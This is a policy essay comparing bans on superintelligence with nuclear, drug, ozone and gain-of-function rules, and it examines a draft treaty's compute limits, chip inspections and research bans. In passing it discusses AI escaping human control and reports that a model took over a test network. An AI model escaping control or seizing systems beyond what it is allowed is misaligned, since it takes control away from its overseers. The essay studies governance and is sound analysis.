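The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. Most of the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt small tests, but they could not agree on a limit. The United States proposed a limit equivalent to 1.8 kg of TNT, and Britain would accept 40–50 kg, according to the Acronym Institute. Russia wanted up to ten tons, and France reportedly wanted 100 to 300 tons.

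UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, describes several objections to any exemption. Monitors would struggle to tell preparations for a tiny test from preparations for a larger one. The physicists Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that tests of 100–200 tons could help countries develop new weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that an exemption would let the most advanced powers keep improving theirs.

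France then announced in June 1995 that it would resume testing, which caused protests around the world. That August, the outrage helped persuade President Clinton to support what the Acronym Institute calls "a real zero", and France and Britain soon followed.

Under a flat ban, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so nobody has to argue about whether a test was 140 kilotons or 460. But a flat ban also forbids peaceful explosions, which China wanted to keep legal. By 1995, however, no member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an active programme of peaceful explosions, and nobody had asked the IAEA for help with one, so countries gave up very little. They would give up far more under a flat ban on advanced AI, because many millions of people already use it.

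Interpretations differ even on what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, prohibits. The nonproliferation scholar Lawrence Scheinman wrote around 2003 that it did not prohibit "hydronuclear" experiments, which release a very small amount of nuclear energy. But according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all understand it to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, which would rule out at least some hydronuclear experiments.

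Very small explosions are also hard to detect. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a low-yield test in June 2020, but the available monitoring data are inconclusive. China and Russia deny American accusations of testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Although 188 countries have signed it, it cannot take effect until nine particular countries, including the United States, ratify it.

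AI abilities such as hacking come in degrees, and a law that allowed no hacking ability at all would ban most useful programming models. A flat ban would suit an act better than an ability. For example, if the law banned letting an AI system train its successor without a person's authorisation, officials would only have to establish whether the act had happened.

### Is AI too different from weapons?

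*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many treat AI chips as the equivalent of plutonium or uranium, because leading developers need large numbers of chips and only a few companies can make them.

Baker argues that with enough preparation, checking how developers use thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. He notes that the strongest verification systems for nuclear materials, missiles and tests have had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, and the record would not include cheating that went undetected.

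Critics cited by Hatz object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even some supporters of chip controls accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history resembles publishing a model's weights, because a bomb cannot be copied for free.

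These objections are strong against copying a nuclear treaty clause by clause, but weaker against *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which uses nuclear arms control as its main model but acknowledges that no analogy fully captures AI. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even when it fails. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might well see an AI treaty the same way if it froze America's lead.

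Scher and colleagues also note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of weapons that already existed, while their draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence from ever existing. They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a closer precedent. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and governments agreed to it before armies had widely used such weapons. It left other military lasers legal, such as rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target. But a rangefinder works without blinding anyone, whereas many of the abilities that would make superintelligence dangerous are the ones its developers hope to sell.

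## What do bans on medicines, chemicals and research show?

Some civilian rules come closer than weapons treaties to a conditional ban on AI, because they ban something but also set out when it is allowed. A company cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, let governments exempt essential uses. The United States refuses to fund experiments that make germs more dangerous, but an experiment can go ahead if reviewers decide that it does not fit that description.

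### How a new medicine becomes legal

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application. The U.S. Code (2020) requires officials to refuse an application if tests show that the drug is unsafe or do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to decide. The company must therefore prove that its drug is safe. It can appeal to a federal court, but the judges must accept the officials' factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, judges would not have to defer to officials in this way.

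The law lets companies test unapproved drugs on people in trials, because they could never meet this standard otherwise. After testing a drug on animals, a company submits its trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA describes four phases of trials.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next phase |
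|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 people | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether it seems to work | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Confirm that it works and look for less common side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Look for rare or long-term harm | |

At those rates, only about six in 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. AI now helps companies find promising drugs faster, but it does little to shorten the trials because patients differ in age, genes, illness and much else, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The center expects companies to press the FDA to accept smaller trials.

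Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests of AI models. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 could suffer liver failure. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approving them. It must withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, or merely that its safety has not been established. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard.

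### Thalidomide and the 1962 reform

American drug law began with rules about labels. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how officials used a 1906 law to fine Clark Stanley $20 because his "snake oil" was mostly mineral oil. The essay compares frontier AI today to that era. California's SB 53 resembles the 1906 law because it requires companies to be honest about a dangerous product without banning it.

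After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. But the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it in a nominal trial. The FDA links birth defects in 17 American children to the drug.

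Thalidomide reached American patients through the exemption for research. An AI law that banned the release of unapproved models but exempted testing would have the same weakness if a company could classify a million customers as testers.

The 1962 reform required companies to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but it did remove many useless products. The FDA re-examined about 3,400 drugs it had approved since 1938 and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

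Officials judge a drug's safety for the use on its label, so the same drug can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Doctors may still prescribe a drug for other uses, and Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. This is tolerable because a trained doctor makes the decision for one patient at a time, but nobody plays that role when a customer finds a new use for an AI model.

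### Harmful drugs approved, useful drugs delayed

The FDA approved the arthritis drug Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that by then it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Smaller mistakes are common. Downing and colleagues examined 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 later needed a serious new safety warning or left the market, though only three were withdrawn.

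The harm done by delaying a drug is harder to measure. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American patients got new drugs years later than British ones, and estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in Britain. The FDA's caution protected Americans from a harmful drug, but it also delayed a class of medicines that does save lives.

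The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs approved each year fell by more than half after the 1962 reform. Its defenders reply that the decline began before the reform and also occurred in other countries. Some of the drugs that never reached the market would have been useless.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate how strict drug trials should be. By convention, a trial has a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. They weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and concluded that the figure should be 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. A single standard can be much too strict for one disease and too lax for another. They could do this calculation because doctors know how many people each disease kills, but nobody has comparable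 figures for losing control of an AI system.

### Would drug approval work for AI?

Geoffrey Hinton called for an AI approval system like the FDA's in October 2026, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the most careful study of the idea, describes drug approval as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, and a company that will need approval for its next product has good reason not to deceive the regulator about its current one.

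Both effects should carry over to AI. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to find out before they could sell them. By contrast, the institute argues that large technology companies treat fines as a routine cost.

But drug approval relies on several conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks:

- A drug is a fixed molecule. An AI model keeps changing after its release.
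- Each drug is for a limited group of patients, so a trial can enrol people much like those who will take it. A general-purpose model has no such group, and it can harm people who never use it.
- Doctors know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. The worst harms from AI may be ones that nobody has seen.
- A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. A thief can copy an unreleased model, and a model may be dangerous to its own developer.

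Some of these problems have partial solutions. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in the EU and UK, a drug company only has to notify regulators of a minor change to a medicine, but needs approval for one that could affect its safety. But it is harder to judge whether a new round of fine-tuning affects safety than whether a new tablet coating does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating AI companies instead of individual models. That would cover models that change every week or are never released, but not customers who modify a model after downloading it.

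*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests requiring a safety case before development starts, to deal with dangers that arise before release. Drug regulators do something similar when they review a company's plans for a trial. But by then they have the results of animal tests, whereas an AI developer would have to base its safety case on earlier models.

Another difficulty is the time a review takes. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that a model lasts only 10–15 months, and that delaying one could slow progress throughout the economy. If a regulator took 180 days, the period the 1962 reform gave the FDA, the review would use up 40–60% of that time. This is a strong argument against reviewing every model, but a weak one against reviewing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

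Regulators could approve models faster by relying more on monitoring after release, but the record with drugs is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had agreed to do on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk. They don't think these obstacles are permanent, since drug approval developed over most of a century and regulators could learn what to measure from lighter AI rules. But they acknowledge that this gradual approach could fail if people cannot recover from the first catastrophe. Congress could learn from thalidomide because the damage, though terrible, was limited.

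### Phasing out chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. As evidence of the damage grew, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

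The protocol limits each country's consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its "ozone depletion potential", the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8, would have a weighted total of 140 tonnes. A limit on training compute could similarly give more weight to an operation used for reinforcement learning than to one used for pretraining. But nobody knows what the weights for AI should be, whereas chemists can calculate how much ozone a gas destroys.

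Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, if majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

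An AI agreement could let governments lower a compute limit in the same way, but they would have to act much more often. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1,300 in four years.

### The exemption for asthma inhalers

After the phase-out, a government could still ask permission to make or import CFCs for an essential use. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and have no acceptable and affordable alternative. The government also had to minimise emissions and use up existing stocks first. Experts reviewed each request, and the protocol's members decided how many tonnes to allow for each year.

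The main example was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to push the medicine into the lungs. Companies had to find another propellant, redesign the valve and test the new inhaler on patients. An immediate ban could have killed people, so governments allowed CFCs for inhalers and reduced the permitted amounts as replacements reached the market. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. The last exemptions for inhalers anywhere ended in the mid-2010s.

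Even this careful transition raised prices for patients, because the new inhalers were patented and had no cheap generic versions. Jena and colleagues found that insured American patients paid an average of $13.60 for an albuterol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the ban.

A similar exemption for AI would be riskier. Ozone damage adds up gradually, so governments could allow a few thousand tonnes of CFCs for inhalers and still save the ozone layer. If a superintelligence could escape control, a single exempted system might cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. Exemptions make more sense for systems whose possible harm is limited, such as a hospital's diagnostic model that exceeds a compute threshold.

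### How much did success depend on substitutes?

The world has phased out about 99% of its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by around 2040. The phase-out probably would not have happened without substitutes, since few governments would have asked people to give up refrigerators.

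But many of the substitutes did not exist when governments signed the protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had abandoned most of its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The prospect of a ban created that market. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those too.

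Supporters of an AI ban can fairly argue that companies might put far more effort into safe designs if unsafe ones were illegal. Specialised systems could also replace general ones for some purposes. But refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, whereas a company that wants AI to run its research would not accept a substitute that could not do that. LawZero's Scientist AI might replace some agents, but it is unproven at full scale.

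### Defining dangerous research on germs

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria to make insulin. The controversy began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy the work.

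Since then, the US government has repeatedly changed its definition of research that needs special control.

| Year | What the rules covered |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins |
| 2014 | A pause in funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals |
| 2017 | Work expected to create an enhanced germ that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people |
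| 2024 | A much longer list of germs, plus work that could give any germ the potential to cause a pandemic |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes, for any germ that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things |

The 2012 list included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed almost 800 people less than a decade earlier. It also covered only the germs it named, so it missed techniques that could apply to others. In 2017, privately funded Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, an extinct virus not on the list, from mail-order DNA. The same method could probably recreate smallpox.

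The 2014 pause, by contrast, covered too much research. It stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. Some researchers had been adapting MERS to infect mice in order to test treatments. The adaptation makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, but not necessarily to people.

The 2017 definition relied on what scientists expected an experiment to produce. NIH decided that the bat coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the special review, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected. These viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. But the case shows that a definition based on expected results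 can miss a worrying experiment even if nobody lies about its purpose.

### The 2026 rules

President Trump ordered new rules on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect, and suspended funding for potentially dangerous research in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. NIH describes it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit government-wide prohibition of its kind.

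The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, making it resist useful drugs, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment only might produce one of the outcomes, independent reviewers decide whether the ban covers it, and should normally do so within 90 days.

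Suppose a scientist wants to know how quickly tuberculosis bacteria will become resistant to a new antibiotic. The obvious method is to grow them with a little of the drug and study the survivors, which are resistant. The scientist is therefore seeking one of the seven outcomes, drug resistance. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether the government may fund the work. The decision depends on how likely the resistant strain is to escape and do serious damage, and on how much weight they give to the benefits for patients, which they should consider according to a footnote.

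About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new ones could be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safer laboratories and training than prohibit the research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

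CIDRAP reported a planned start of mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review process, so a slow agency can prolong it.

### Banning AI research by its expected result

These rules are the closest precedent for a ban on recursive self-improvement, or for the research bans in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They suggest that officials can recognise the clearest cases. The ferret experiments would plainly lose their funding under the 2026 definition, and a plan to let an AI system design and train its successor would be just as easy to identify. Work like the tuberculosis experiment is harder to judge, because it has an ordinary purpose and a small chance of a forbidden result. Much AI research is like this, including work on coding assistants.

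The rule on unexpected results is the most useful idea for AI. A scientist who finds that an experiment may meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report the danger can lose federal funding for up to five years. An AI law could require a company to stop training and notify officials if a model unexpectedly became much better at hacking. The law would also have to protect those who report honestly from prosecution, as the British draft would.

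The American rules apply only to federally funded research. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow them, and the US government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work will take further legislation. This is the rules' main weakness, and it would be much worse for AI, because private companies pay for most frontier AI and cutting off grants would barely affect it. The rules also leave most purely computational work legal, including designing new germs on a computer, unless it involves foreign countries or institutions on a US list of concern.

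Reviewers would find AI projects harder to judge, too. A biologist's proposal usually describes a specific germ and the change to be made to it, but a large training run improves many abilities at once, and its developer may not know which ones until it is over. Companies would also fight harder over the definition, because an AI system that can do research could be worth a lot of money, while a more transmissible flu virus has no commercial market.

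## Could a ban be checked and enforced across borders?

If one country banned superintelligence, companies elsewhere could still build it, and a system that escaped human control abroad could harm people everywhere. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed plan for a worldwide ban led by the United States and China. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would mainly count and watch chips. The treaty would also ban some AI research, which is much harder to check.

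### What the draft treaty prohibits

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove that a project was close to succeeding.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
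| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited without an exemption |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, to improve a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

A developer in the middle band would have to show officials all its code and training data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

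Several well-known models of 2025 exceeded the main limit by only a small multiple. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it about fourfold and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published, about fivefold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since nobody can recall published weights, but could not train them much further.

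The treaty would also let existing services such as ChatGPT keep running and encourage specialised AI for medicine, climate science and industry. Officials could let developers of specialised systems exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations under supervision, so a large weather model might get permission.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and a company with a small cluster could move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

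Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips would take a long time to break the training limit. They assume that each H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second with fast, low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them would need

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about two years.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | How hard they are to find | Expected registration |
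|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | May be difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

*Estimates by Scher and colleagues.*

The treaty gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to its appendix, registering the smallest ones is expected to take until the second year.

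Owners would have to report their chips, and officials would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the largest sites by their electrical substations and waste heat. Inspectors would also visit buildings that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly turned one into a data centre. For smaller clusters, governments could run sting operations against smugglers and pay owners to hand over chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so officials would miss many chips if they relied on sales records.

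Each government would search its own territory, and the hardest case is a government that hides chips on purpose. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1% of them. A search could find the other 99% and still fail, because the 10,000 hidden chips could do about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, more than 300 times the limit.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

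Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but non-members could not buy from them, which would give countries a reason to join. Taiwan's position is awkward because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's own chip industry would also need inspectors.

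Checking and enforcing a ban across borders raises legal, commercial and sovereignty problems as well as technical ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out the non-technical problems and does not settle whether people could use consumer graphics chips to break an agreement.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Companies would use declared chips to run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training new ones. Training requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. They exchange much less when running a finished model. Inspectors could insist on slow cables between groups of chips, so that a company could serve its customers but not train a large model efficiently. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs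 to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Chips that securely reported their own activity would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take two to five years to develop.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training a model and running it less clear. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts at a task, and only some of it into adjusting the weights. A company might produce the attempts at a site that seemed to be serving customers, then train on them elsewhere.

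Running an existing model may also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That is no longer a safe assumption, given METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by November 2026. They accept that once a model can automate much of AI development, a treaty must control both how people use it and how they train new ones. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking cables.

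The draft is therefore already somewhat out of date. It would allow continued use of GPT-6 Astra, which took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but forbid a new, much weaker general-purpose model trained with slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

### Inspections, whistleblowers and force

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if all its members agreed. It would oversee a technical body that employs specialists and proposes changes to the limits.

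A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the consensus rule would let the United States or China block any inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it.

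Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having American and Chinese intelligence agencies check compliance independently, with access to all the technical body's data. That should work for large sites, but satellite images cannot show what 500 chips in an office basement are doing.

Whistleblowers might expose secret violations. The treaty would void confidentiality agreements that stop people reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests also paying whistleblowers, as a US programme does for reports of financial misconduct. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer on a secret military project would still have to get their family out of the country. A defector did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for more than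 a decade.

If members caught someone building superintelligence, they would normally start with sanctions. The treaty also allows them to sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The treaty covers non-members too, and members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows its rules. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

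A non-member would have made no such promise and might well treat the attack as the start of a war. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war, and either could veto a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Between them, the main deterrent to cheating would be the fear that the other side would start racing again.

### Which research would be illegal?

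Better training methods undermine limits on computing power, so the treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions extend to research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many small, scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspectors. Officials would decide which research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

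Research on a particular application stays legal unless it advances general abilities, which is the hardest line to draw. For example, a hospital researcher might find a way to train an X-ray model with half the usual computation. If the method also works for language models, it is the kind of discovery the treaty is meant to prevent, even if the researcher has no interest in language models. Officials would answer questions about the boundary, and each country would need a secure way to report accidental discoveries. But the draft does not specify whether reporting one would protect the researcher from punishment.

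A ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban was constitutional.

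Enforcement would be difficult because useful research can require very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". The treaty would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without monitoring. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them properly takes more chips. Few people can do this work, too, probably tens of thousands.

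Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to 1–10% of its previous level. If training now becomes six times as efficient each year, and progress slowed in proportion to effort, the annual improvement would fall to between 2% and 20%. Over 30 years, training would become between 1.7 and 216 times as efficient. At the upper end, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup>, so anyone could train it without approval unless officials had lowered the limits. A halt lasting decades would need enforcement that kept research effort much closer to 1% of its previous level than to 10%.

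Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. They include stationing auditors inside AI companies, monitoring employees' computers, interviewing researchers and using lie detectors, which scientists have not established as reliable. Some of these would be serious intrusions on people who had done nothing wrong, and Scher accepts that some may turn out to be undesirable. The proposed safeguards would help a little:

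- An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, so that foreign inspectors never saw its trade secrets.
- An international judge, whom the host country had agreed to, could approve searches.
- A researcher's own government could supervise interviews.

Researchers in an authoritarian country would get little protection from the last of these.

As AI systems take over more research, inspectors would have to monitor them too. This raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but anyone can copy an AI system, and a small one might run on a home computer.

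### The costs that supporters admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Inspections could also leak commercial and military secrets. To limit this risk, the draft would keep copies of code and data inside the facility and use more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies.

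Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They argue that the current path is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. This argument is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for someone who doubts that anyone will build it, since the monitoring would begin immediately and could last for decades. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control, but the draft leaves much of the detail to each country.

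### Would a ban hand the lead to a rival?

Many opponents of a ban fear that a country that stopped development would fall behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

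This objection is strong against a ban in one country, and Scher and colleagues largely agree with it. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country.

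Their reply to the fear of losing the race is that nobody wins if the result escapes control. Suppose one country stops and the other is deciding whether to cheat. Let *G* be the value to the cheat of having a superintelligence it controls, *H* the value of a joint halt, *L* the loss if the system escapes, and *p* the chance that it does. Cheating pays only if

*p* < (*G* − *H*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10, *H* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, cheating is the better choice only when the chance of losing control is below 0.9%. If *L* is only 10, cheating is better whenever the chance is below 45%. A government that sees a 10% chance of extinction would therefore have good reason to keep the treaty, but one that sees a 10% chance of a recoverable disaster would be tempted to break it. Inspectors can reassure each country that the other has stopped, but they cannot persuade a government that superintelligence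 is dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed in writing to talk about AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to this after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

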